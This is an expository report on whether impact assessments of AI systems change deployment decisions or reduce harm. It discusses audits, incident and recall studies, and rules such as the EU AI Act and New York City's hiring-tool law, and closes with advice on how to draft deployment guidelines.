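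Outside pressure also affects whether an organisation adopts a system. Kawakami and colleagues used interviews and design exercises to study how US public agencies decide whether to create or adopt AI tools. According to Chappidi and Singh, the study identified pressure from other organisations as a critical influence, and showed that frontline workers' concerns often did not match those of people with more power. In a related study, Kawakami and colleagues noted that most toolkits for responsible AI are written on the assumption that someone has already decided to build the system. An agency can therefore complete such a toolkit without asking its caseworkers whether they want the system.

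A system that an organisation abandons under pressure may come back. Chappidi and Singh excluded some apparent abandonments for this reason. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later operated them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest, which may have been the right response if facial analysis was the problem.

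Practitioners also expected to return to many of the projects they had dropped, once they had more time, staff or partners. Others found it easier or cheaper to buy a similar product. The organisation then still deploys a system, and it may know less about that system than about the one it abandoned.

### How often does an assessment stop a deployment?

None of these studies identifies a deployment that an impact assessment stopped. By contrast, public criticism or legal trouble helped lead organisations to withdraw systems in many documented cases. The survey also suggests that poor data, poor performance and lack of money end many projects before the public hears of them. In Amsterdam, too, the decisive evidence was the model's performance on real applications.

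Assessments have surely stopped some projects, but these cases leave few traces. A Canadian department publishes only its final assessment, so if the first one persuades it to drop the project, there may be nothing to publish. A company that cancels a product after an internal review has no reason to announce it. Chappidi and Singh's categories do not include impact assessments either. If a company abandoned a model after an assessment, the case would count as an ethical concern if the assessment found discrimination, or as a development problem if it found that the data were useless.

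Still, there are reasons to expect the number to be low. Assessments often begin after someone has committed to the project, the people who carry them out usually lack the power to stop it, and adding a safeguard is easier than cancelling. Impact assessments outside AI have similar problems. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials often do the minimum and miss the assessments' aims. Dutch officials, for example, tended to fill in the template for assessing new regulations late in the process, when there was little room to consider alternatives.

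Cancelling a system is also a high bar for judging whether an assessment changed a decision. An assessment that leads a clinic to keep a receptionist on the line has changed a decision, even though the clinic still deploys the software. Amsterdam's removal of age from its model was similar. Such changes are probably much more common than cancellations, but they are even harder to count, because an organisation would have to publish both what it planned before the assessment and what it did afterwards.

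## Is there evidence that harm is reduced?

Changing a decision protects people only if the new decision turns out better than the original would have. Amsterdam's team removed age from its welfare model after objections, but this alone does not show that anyone was spared a needless investigation. To find out whether assessments reduce harm, researchers have to measure what happens to people and estimate what would have happened without the assessment.

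### Four things a study can measure

| What a study measures | Example at the clinic | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The clinic wrote an assessment | Counts of published assessments |
| Harms listed | The assessment includes callers learning to say "getting worse" | User studies of methods for foreseeing harm |
| Decisions changed | The clinic keeps a receptionist on the line | Case studies and small surveys |
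| Harm to people | Patients who describe their symptoms plainly wait no longer than others | Little, and mostly about measures other than impact assessment |

A clinic can do well on the first three and fail on the last. For example, it might list the risk and keep a receptionist on the line, but the receptionist might also give a same-day slot to anyone who says the phrase.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how little we can learn about harm from documents. The law requires a yearly bias audit, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a study by Wright and colleagues of 391 employers, only 5% of whom had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) above 0.80, a common US benchmark. The tools may be fair,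 or employers with worse results may not have posted them. Either way, the audits don't measure how many applicants unfairly missed out on a job.

### Why assessed systems can look worse

Simply comparing the harms from assessed and unassessed systems could overstate the benefit of assessment, because organisations that choose to assess their systems are probably more careful in other ways too. A hospital that assesses its software may also train its staff better and answer complaints faster, so its patients might suffer less harm even if the assessment had no effect.

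The bias can also run the other way, because many rules require assessments only for riskier systems. Suppose there are 500 high-risk systems and 1,000 low-risk ones, and that assessment halves the chance of serious harm in both groups:

| | Assessed | Of these, harmful | Not assessed | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Low-risk systems | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
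| **All systems** | **500** | **41 (8.2%)** | **1,000** | **38 (3.8%)** |

Assessed systems are more than twice as likely to cause harm, even though assessment reduces harm. A researcher who knew each system's risk group could correct for this and find that 60 of the 1,500 systems would be harmful if every organisation assessed its systems, compared with 120 if none did. But researchers seldom know the risk group of an unassessed system. In Canada, for instance, a system gets an impact level only when a department completes the questionnaire.

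Officials sometimes choose the safest cases instead. The Scottish Government's literature review cites a study of "poverty proofing" in Ireland, a process meant to show how policies might affect poor people. Departments applied it mainly to policies that were already designed to reduce poverty. Simply comparing assessed policies with unassessed ones would have made the assessments look very effective.

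Avoided harm also cannot be observed directly. If the clinic's software puts callers with chest pain through to a person, nobody can identify a caller who would otherwise have died. An assessment may even increase the number of recorded harms, because an organisation that sets up a complaints line will hear about problems it used to miss.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases leave out systems that caused no harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found no documented data protection assessment in 99.6% of them. The figure might be just as high for harmless systems, in which case it would not be evidence either way on whether assessment helps. The study also searched news and other reports for keywords, which could miss assessments because a journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice has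 little reason to mention one. EU data protection law applied to only 219 of the incidents.

Most strikingly, Mumtaz and colleagues judged organisations at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring rules in 87.5% of the incidents that the organisations had discovered themselves, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders had discovered. But they counted how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so part of this gap follows from how they measured it. Organisations had discovered only 24 of the incidents themselves, and Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general.

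Better incident records would help with some of this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that definitions, categories and reporting practices differ across the field, which makes incidents hard to compare. But even a complete list of incidents couldn't show whether harm had been reduced without a matching list of systems that had gone well.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it authorises and records their recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to these records and found that manufacturers had recalled 60. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type,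 clearance period and medical specialty.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and got a weaker result. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but this threefold difference shrank after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

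Some of the shrinkage is reasonable, because devices that combine software with hardware are recalled much more often than standalone software. But the model also adjusted for problems reported after release. If clinical testing prevents recalls by preventing those problems, this adjustment hides part of the benefit, and the true difference could be larger than the adjusted one.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them and hurt fewer patients, while a fault that nobody notices leads to no recall. Both studies are about clinical testing, only one of the things an impact assessment might lead a developer to do. They give moderate support for testing medical AI before release, but very little evidence that completing a questionnaire reduces harm.

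### Naming companies in public

Some of the best before-and-after evidence comes from an outside audit. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament and found the most errors for women with darker skin. They sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

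Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the error rates of the groups that each product served worst and best:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
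| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates also fell, so the improvement did not come at other groups' expense.

Naming the companies probably contributed to the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. Amazon and Kairos are a weaker comparison than they seem, because nobody had tested them in 2017. They might have started out worse and improved just as much.

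The result is also weak evidence about whether companies would find such problems by assessing themselves. Outsiders chose the test, ran it and published the results for rival products side by side, which put each company under pressure to keep up with the others. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up audit. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

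A lower error rate on test photographs does not mean less harm, either. Misclassifying a politician's picture in a test harms nobody, and the follow-up did not cover the people who encounter the software in use. Greater accuracy might even encourage police forces to use face analysis more. The repair also created a new problem, because to diversify its data IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose subjects had never agreed to appear in it.

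### A mitigation that met its target

Researchers can also test a single mitigation by running a system with and without it. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts, because its software could show them disproportionately to some groups even if the advertiser had not asked for this. Under the settlement, an advert's "variance" measures how far each group's share of the views differs from the share expected from the people eligible to see it. It is half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs. If men and women are each expected to receive 50% of the views but receive 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%.

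Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelled one in each pair as a housing advert, which turned on Meta's correction. The adverts were actually for products and services such as hair products, golf and universities, because Meta does not allow unlabelled housing adverts. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it.

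The researchers could not see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected adverts. This makes those adverts look close to the expected shares. But the raw figures also changed, with Black users accounting for 60% to 65% of a hair product advert's views without the correction and 43% to 44% with it, although the target audience was evenly split between Black and white people.

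The correction also unintentionally reduced the number of people adverts reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of the six tests of the hair product advert, both groups being compared saw it less. Housing adverts might have become more evenly distributed partly because fewer people saw them. The settlement's measure does not capture this loss because it counts views rather than people. For example, an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman would count as perfectly balanced.

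Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit adverts. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advert as a job advert and as a credit advert, Black users still accounted for 55% to 60% of the views, much closer to the uncorrected result. The test covered only one advert and three audiences for each label, but it suggests that the legal targets mattered.

### A gap that closed by itself

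The Meta experiment had a comparison group. Without one, a researcher can easily credit an assessment with a change that would have happened anyway, as Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa shows. This public employment agency uses a commercial platform to search for candidates, and its staff then shortlist some for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

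In 2017, the shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. By 2022, the gap was about 1.3 points, although there is no record that anyone retrained the software or tried to fix the problem. If the agency had carried out an impact assessment in 2019, researchers comparing the gap before and after would probably have judged the assessment a success.

The gap narrowed partly because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, which may be because more people applied for each vacancy. If women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, halving both rates would still have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The lower overall rate doesn't explain the rest of the narrowing, and Galdón-Clavell makes no claim about the cause.

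The audit also shows that whether a study finds harm can depend on which outcome it measures. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76, while for part-time jobs women did slightly better than men. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce, either because the service did not reach them or because somebody had removed their records. The audit lacks information on candidates' qualifications, so it cannot show how much of the gap is unfair.

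### Measuring whether a deployment achieves its purpose

A staged release can provide the missing comparison group. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect, with a collection of 1.5 million petitions.

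Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the countries that had the tool. If the share of petitions that attract a comment fell by 4 points in those countries and by 1.5 points in Australia, the estimated effect would be −2.5 points, since the other 1.5 would probably have happened anyway. This works only if all the countries would have changed in the same way without the tool. To check this, the researchers confirmed that the countries' earlier trends were parallel.

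The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49%, and independent raters considered petitions written with access to it better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3. The tool may therefore have had no effect on this share or reduced it, but it is unlikely to have increased it much. The average similarity between petitions also rose by 23%.

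The main outcome that Corpus and colleagues chose in advance was a sign of support from another person, which is something petitioners want. Someone who judged the tool by the quality of its text would have called it a success. The researchers added the measure of similarity later. This is a reasonable way to look for an unintended effect, but a result that researchers planned to test is usually stronger evidence.

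The study evaluated a writing tool, but researchers could use the same method to evaluate impact assessments. It required no special experiment, only a delay in one country and records that outsiders could collect. Good evidence about outcomes does not guarantee that an organisation will act on it. Change.org has since made the tool more prominent, and by early 2026 some visitors to its home page could no longer start a petition without it.

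### What older fields have learned

Whether assessment reduces harm appears to be unsettled even in older fields such as environmental assessment, which has existed since 1969. The Scottish Government's review covers environmental, equality, health, regulatory and rural assessments of government policies, and more than a quarter of its references date from before 2010. It evaluates the assessments by whether they changed policies, widened participation and taught officials anything, but does not compare rates of illness or pollution with and without an assessment.

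The findings conflict even on whether assessments change policies. In a study of 47 health impact assessments in Australia and New Zealand, 65% led directly to a change. A review of 135 assessments from around the world found little evidence that health issues were included in plans or acted on. The two studies covered different assessments and may have used different standards. In the Australian and New Zealand research, 94% of 45 authors thought their assessments had made a difference, which is unsurprising because they were judging their own work.

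How often assessments succeed also depends on how success is defined. One European study called an assessment "directly effective" if officials took health into account and changed the decision because of it. An assessment was "generally effective" if officials considered it but kept the plan, for example because the health effects were negligible. It was "opportunistically effective" if the plan changed but officials would have made the same decision anyway. By these definitions, 16 of the 17 assessments studied were effective in some way, although none led anyone to cancel a plan.

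Regulatory assessments, which estimate the costs and benefits of new rules, have a mixed record. In a study of 31 assessments from the EU and the UK, officials used 13 to understand the problem better, but 16 were perfunctory (an assessment could fall into more than one category). A Dutch environmental test for draft laws mostly added environmental information to the explanatory notes and did little to improve the laws.

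The most encouraging result comes from the United States, where a review of 50 cases of "environmental justice" analysis, mostly of particular projects, found that 33 ended in a remedy such as stopping construction, closing a site, cleaning it up or paying substantial compensation. This is closer to evidence of reduced harm than anything else in the Scottish review, because a closed site no longer pollutes its neighbours. But the analysis may not have been the only cause of these remedies, since other research found that state agencies paid more attention to communities where environmental justice organisations were active.

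Several conditions seem to make impact assessments more effective. Regulatory assessments improved officials' understanding more when they began early and involved outside consultants. Some health assessments had no influence because they came after the decision. In Ireland, legal challenges to poor environmental assessments and an environmental agency that championed the process led more sectors to take part. A study of four Irish health assessments suggests that such assessments work better locally, where there is more consultation. These findings come mostly from case studies, but they fit the evidence on AI, where assessments also tend to start late and outside pressure often succeeds when internal advice does not.

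### How far does the comparison carry to AI?

The comparison is most useful for predicting how organisations will behave, because a manager who has already bought a system is probably no keener to hear bad news than an official who has already chosen a policy. It is less useful for estimating benefits, because an AI deployment is more like a single project, such as a road, than a national policy. The Scottish review mostly leaves out the large literature on environmental assessment of plans and projects, so the review's mixed results may come from the less relevant half of the field. People affected by AI also have less chance to object, because residents can see a waste site and organise against it, while benefit applicants may not know that software has ranked them, or who else it has ranked low.

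The effects of AI systems should be easier to study than those in older fields. A government builds a particular motorway once, but hundreds of agencies may install similar software, and many systems record every decision. Dutch researchers studying health assessments found that problems such as obesity had so many causes that the analyses were inconclusive. Checking whether an office wrongly refused a benefit is much easier. The difficulty of proving an effect in older fields is therefore not a good reason to avoid trying with AI.

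### Two studies that could answer the question

A government could introduce compulsory assessments in phases. For the software that municipalities use to rank welfare applications, for example, it could draw lots to decide which municipalities begin in each half-year. Every municipality would eventually have to comply, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

The outcome would be the share of applicants who wrongly lost a benefit or waited too long for it. Independent caseworkers would re-examine a random sample of files from every municipality, without knowing which municipalities had begun. The study would not rely on complaints, because an assessment might increase them by making it easier to complain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming types of harm in advance and measuring them identically in both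 groups. To find unforeseen effects, the researchers should also ask applicants in both groups an open question about what went wrong.

*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) advises researchers to work out beforehand how large an effect their sample could detect. Suppose wrongful decisions average 6% of files, and the rate typically varies by two percentage points between municipalities. A simple two-group trial would need about 44 municipalities, with 400 files from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. A phased study could need fewer, because it can also compare each municipality with its own earlier rate.

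A trial that counted harmful systems instead of harmed people would be much less practical. If assessment cut the share of harmful systems from 8% to 4%, as in the invented example above, the trial would need about 1,100 systems to have the same chance of detecting the reduction, while Canada's whole register has 409.

The second study would vary the depth of review. Every system would get the standard review, because some officials may consider it wrong to leave a risky system unassessed for the sake of research. For half of the systems, chosen at random, the people affected would also be consulted, and an outside reviewer would have the power to require a pilot. To make the results comparable, the study could be limited to systems that help decide who receives a public service, and several governments might have to take part to provide enough of them.

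Researchers would then measure wrongful refusals and delays for a year among everyone who used each service, even if the agency had abandoned the system after the review. Leaving out abandoned systems would hide both the benefit of stopping a bad system and the harm of returning to a bad manual process, such as Amsterdam's, in which caseworkers were biased. The researchers should also record which harms each review listed and which decisions it changed. If the deeper review failed to reduce harm, they could then tell whether it had found nothing new, the agency had ignored its findings, or the agency had chosen a remedy that didn't work.

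## How should a deployment guideline be written?

Guideline writers have little evidence about which rules reduce harm. They have more evidence about how rules fail, because governments and companies have tried several kinds of rules for AI, and older forms of impact assessment have gone wrong in similar ways for decades.

The designs differ in how binding they are. The EU AI Act binds developers and deployers across the EU. M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office, gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Colorado passed an act on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before it took effect, so it is mainly useful here as an example of drafting. New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. NIST's risk framework is voluntary, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022,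 binds only Microsoft.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The duties for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since the amendment. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

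### Ten parts of an accountable assessment

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, compares five older kinds of assessment, which cover public finances, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy. Moss and colleagues found ten components in all of them, each with its own ways of failing. The table gives one or two failures for each:

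| Component | What the drafter has to settle | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or norm gives the process authority | The wording is too vague to enforce |
| Actor and forum | Who has to explain themselves, and to whom | An organisation judges itself |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Exemptions let people avoid it |
| Time frame | When it happens and how often | It comes too early, too late or only once |
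| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy or jargon keeps the public out |
| Public consultation | Who contributes | Consultation is a formality, or people cannot afford to take part |
| Method | How assessors predict effects | A checklist involves no contact with the real world |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They lack expertise, access or independence |
| Impacts | What the assessors measure | The measures leave out some harms |
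| Harms and redress | What happens to people who are hurt | Nobody hears about harms that the assessment missed |

The second component matters most to Moss and colleagues. They use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. By this definition, a company that assesses its own product and decides for itself what to do about the findings is not accountable, even if it acts well, because it has no forum to answer to.

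A case from Wyoming includes all ten components. In 2014 the company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land. It hired consultants to survey the site. They compared the plan with a smaller one and with building nothing. The public could read their report and comment on it. The Bureau of Land Management, which could have refused the permit, then made the decision.

Moss and colleagues do not recommend one arrangement for every AI system. They based their framework on laws and past assessments, not on measured outcomes, so a drafter should treat it as a list of known weaknesses, bearing in mind that a guideline that avoids them all could still fail to protect anyone.

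### Which systems are covered?

A guideline can list the uses it covers. The EU's list of high-risk uses, summarised in the European Commission's *AI Act*, includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. A buyer can check such a list in minutes, but whether it covers a system depends on the system's intended purpose. The list includes software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, but not software that books appointments. A clinic's phone system that its developer sells only for booking may therefore fall outside the list, even if in practice it decides who gets a same-day slot.

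The 2026 regulation goes beyond intended purpose in one area. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban by releasing a system intended for this, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A drafter could use the same test to make developers responsible for foreseeable misuse that causes less extreme harms, although people will argue about which safeguards are reasonable.

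Instead of listing uses, a guideline can test how much the AI's output matters to a decision. M-25-21 covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people, and Colorado's act covers systems that are a "substantial factor" in such a decision. These tests can cover uses that nobody thought to list, but only the organisation knows how much its staff rely on the output.

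### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when an organisation applies such a test to itself. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules for applying the law narrowed this phrase, so that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40%, an interview 40% and the CV 20% is therefore outside the law.

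An employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone. In a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or used one and decided it did not count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

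The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

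Better call routing would help only a little, because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a similar problem with job adverts that Facebook showed only to men. A lawyer for the women who complained said plaintiffs were hard to find because "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

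The EU also lets developers exempt a system on the high-risk list if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the developer has to document this conclusion before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the document. Lawmakers simplified the registration in 2026 but kept it. A developer can still claim a false exemption, but doing so leaves a record that somebody can challenge. Requiring such a record is probably the easiest improvement a drafter can make to any scope rule.

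### What should the assessment measure?

The impact ratios in New York's audits can miss unfair rejections. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a gap in their work history, and the same share of men and women have gaps. Its impact ratio by sex would be a perfect 1.0, but the tool would still unfairly reject someone who had spent a year in hospital.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), explain how this gap arises. A harm happens to a particular person in particular circumstances. To compare harms and assign responsibility for them, institutions convert them into "impacts", which are standard measures such as a difference in error rates. An impact is a stand-in for a harm, much as cost was for illness in the hospital software. An organisation that has to report the measure has a reason to improve it whether or not anyone is better off.

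Their main example is Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar, from which about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 the company hired the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility, which interviewed roughly 60 people in the country. The firm's report described effects on abstract rights. Under the right to security, for example, it listed the risk that Facebook might fail to remove accounts used to incite violence. It did not discuss the refugee crisis that had prompted the study, and it mentioned genocide only twice, both times in connection with something helpful Facebook had done or could do.

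Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military, partly because of the assessment and partly because of public pressure. But the assessment came after the violence, and Facebook alone decided which findings to act on.

Guidelines need some standard measures, because a regulator would struggle to compare hundreds of essays about harm. But drafters can ask the team to describe the harm in ordinary words ("someone who could do the job never gets an interview") before choosing a measure, so that a reader can judge how well the measure fits. If the form begins with the measure, the team may never discuss the harm.

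The guideline should also cover systems that work as intended. Moss and colleagues point out that face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person when it fails and discourage people from attending a protest when it works. An assessment that covers only errors would rate a more accurate system as safer in both cases.

### Who carries it out?

The main argument for letting developers assess their own systems is that they usually know the most about them. Selbst (2021) accepts this argument in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* and says that assessments have two goals. The first is to make developers think about harm early, while changes are easy to make. The second is to produce documents that outsiders can use to hold developers to account and to write better rules later.

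Selbst expects private companies to weaken the first goal, drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law bans discrimination but leaves the details open. Employers create offices, policies and training courses to show that they comply, and their managers describe the problem in business terms, such as the risk of a lawsuit. Judges then accept the offices and policies as evidence of compliance, even if the workplace is no fairer, so employers in effect decide what the law means. Metcalf and colleagues warn that "impact assessment" could likewise come to mean just ticking a box to confirm that an assessment was done.

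Selbst concludes that assessments will improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want more than compliance, though the documents could be worth having anyway. The prediction is based on other areas of law, but it fits the behaviour of the data scientists who filled in responsible-AI templates afterwards to satisfy clients. It also suggests that a guideline should be precise where a firm might otherwise reinterpret it. A firm has much less room to reinterpret "a caller who reports chest pain must reach a person within two minutes" than "take appropriate steps to ensure fairness".

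Outside assessors reduce the conflict of interest, but they may see only what the company shows them, and may soften their findings if they depend on clients for more work. Moss and colleagues suggest separate or pooled funding, which a regulator could arrange more easily than a single company could. A sensible compromise for most organisations is to have the project team write the assessment and someone outside the team check it.

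Deployers also need information from developers. Under the EU Act, a company that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one takes on a developer's duties, and the original developer must give it documentation, disclose known limitations and provide access for testing. But the original developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A buyer should ask about limitations before signing, because the terms of use could remove its right to ask later.

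### Who can refuse deployment?

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but the assessment carries no power to refuse deployment. The requirement, in Article 27, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The deployer sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority (European Commission, *Article 27*) and does not have to wait for approval. An authority can act against a system that breaks other parts of the Act, but a deployer can predict a serious harm, report it accurately and go ahead.

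Other rules call for an explicit decision, such as NIST's go/no-go approval. M-25-21 requires an official to sign to accept the remaining risk, and an agency must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Microsoft's standard requires a central office to review certain sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's legal position or cause injury.

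A reviewer with a veto may refuse too often, because reviewers get blamed for harms they allowed but seldom for benefits they delayed. A deadline and a duty to give reasons would limit this. In practice, the greater danger seems to be that projects continue when they should stop. Amsterdam carried on after its Participation Council advised it to stop, and company leaders often respond to warnings by asking for another safeguard. The decision should belong to somebody senior who did not commission the project and will not be embarrassed if it ends.

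Requiring a signature is useful even if the signer can't veto the deployment. A manager who has to sign "I accept that some callers with chest pain may reach the booking line" is likely to ask another question before signing.

### Who is heard, and what is published?

The EU's rules on consultation are weak. *Recital 96*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, says deployers "could involve" relevant stakeholders where appropriate. M-25-21 directs agencies to consult the system's users and the public, also where appropriate. This flexibility suits a small project, but the people affected are often the best source of information about unforeseen effects, and a busy team will rarely decide that consulting them is appropriate.

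Compulsory consultation is not necessarily useful. Moss and colleagues describe requirements that amount to little more than notifying people. They also note that consultation takes work, which organisations should recognise and sometimes pay for. A guideline can address both problems by requiring organisations to pay participants and to answer each piece of advice in writing, with reasons if they reject it.

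Publishing assessments involves a trade-off. Assessors may write less about their doubts if they know that journalists and lawyers will read the assessment. But if nobody outside the organisation sees it, a company can hide a bad one. Moss and colleagues raise this concern about data protection assessments, which companies publish only if they choose to. Under the EU's intermediate arrangement, the authority receives the whole template, and public bodies also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database.

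A guideline could do the same and also require the summary to state what changed because of the assessment. A single sentence, such as "we planned to close the phone line and decided to keep it", would help researchers count such changes. Organisations should also publish summaries for abandoned projects, because otherwise the public sees only the assessments that ended in approval.

### When is it due, and when is it redone?

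Existing rules answer these questions in different ways:

| Rule | First assessment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Before first use | When the deployer considers the information out of date |
| M-25-21 | Before deployment | On a schedule the agency sets |
| Colorado's act, as passed in 2024 | When the deployer's duties begin | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
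| Local Law 144 | Within the year before use | Every year |
| Microsoft's standard | Early in development | Every year, for new uses and before each release stage |

Microsoft sets the most demanding schedule for assessments. Assessing a system both early and late, as Canada also requires, takes more work but eases the Collingridge dilemma. An organisation that buys its software should do the early assessment before it signs the contract.

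Pilots also need a clear rule. M-25-21 exempts small, time-limited pilots from the minimum safeguards if the agency tracks them centrally and meets other conditions. The exemption makes it easier to learn from a trial, but the people in Amsterdam's pilot faced real investigations. An exemption is easier to justify for trials that use past cases or volunteers.

Repeating an assessment on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but a system can change the day after its review. A rule that requires a new assessment when something changes, like the EU's, responds faster but relies on the deployer to recognise the change. For example, the clinic's callers might learn to say "getting worse" while its software stays the same. A good guideline therefore schedules regular reviews and adds triggers for extra ones. These triggers should include signs that people's behaviour has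 changed, such as a rise in complaints or in one group's waiting times.

The EU also allows a deployer to rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the developer. This saves work when 50 branches of a bank use the same tool in the same way, but it is riskier when a rural clinic uses a city hospital's assessment.

### What happens on breach?

A fine does little to deter an organisation that is unlikely to be caught. If an audit costs $20,000 and the chance of detection is 1%, an employer who considers only money will skip the audit unless the fine is above $2 million. New York City's Local Law 144 sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation. Each day can count as a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only for an employer the city had noticed. Complying also carried a risk, because someone suing the employer might use a poor published impact ratio as evidence.

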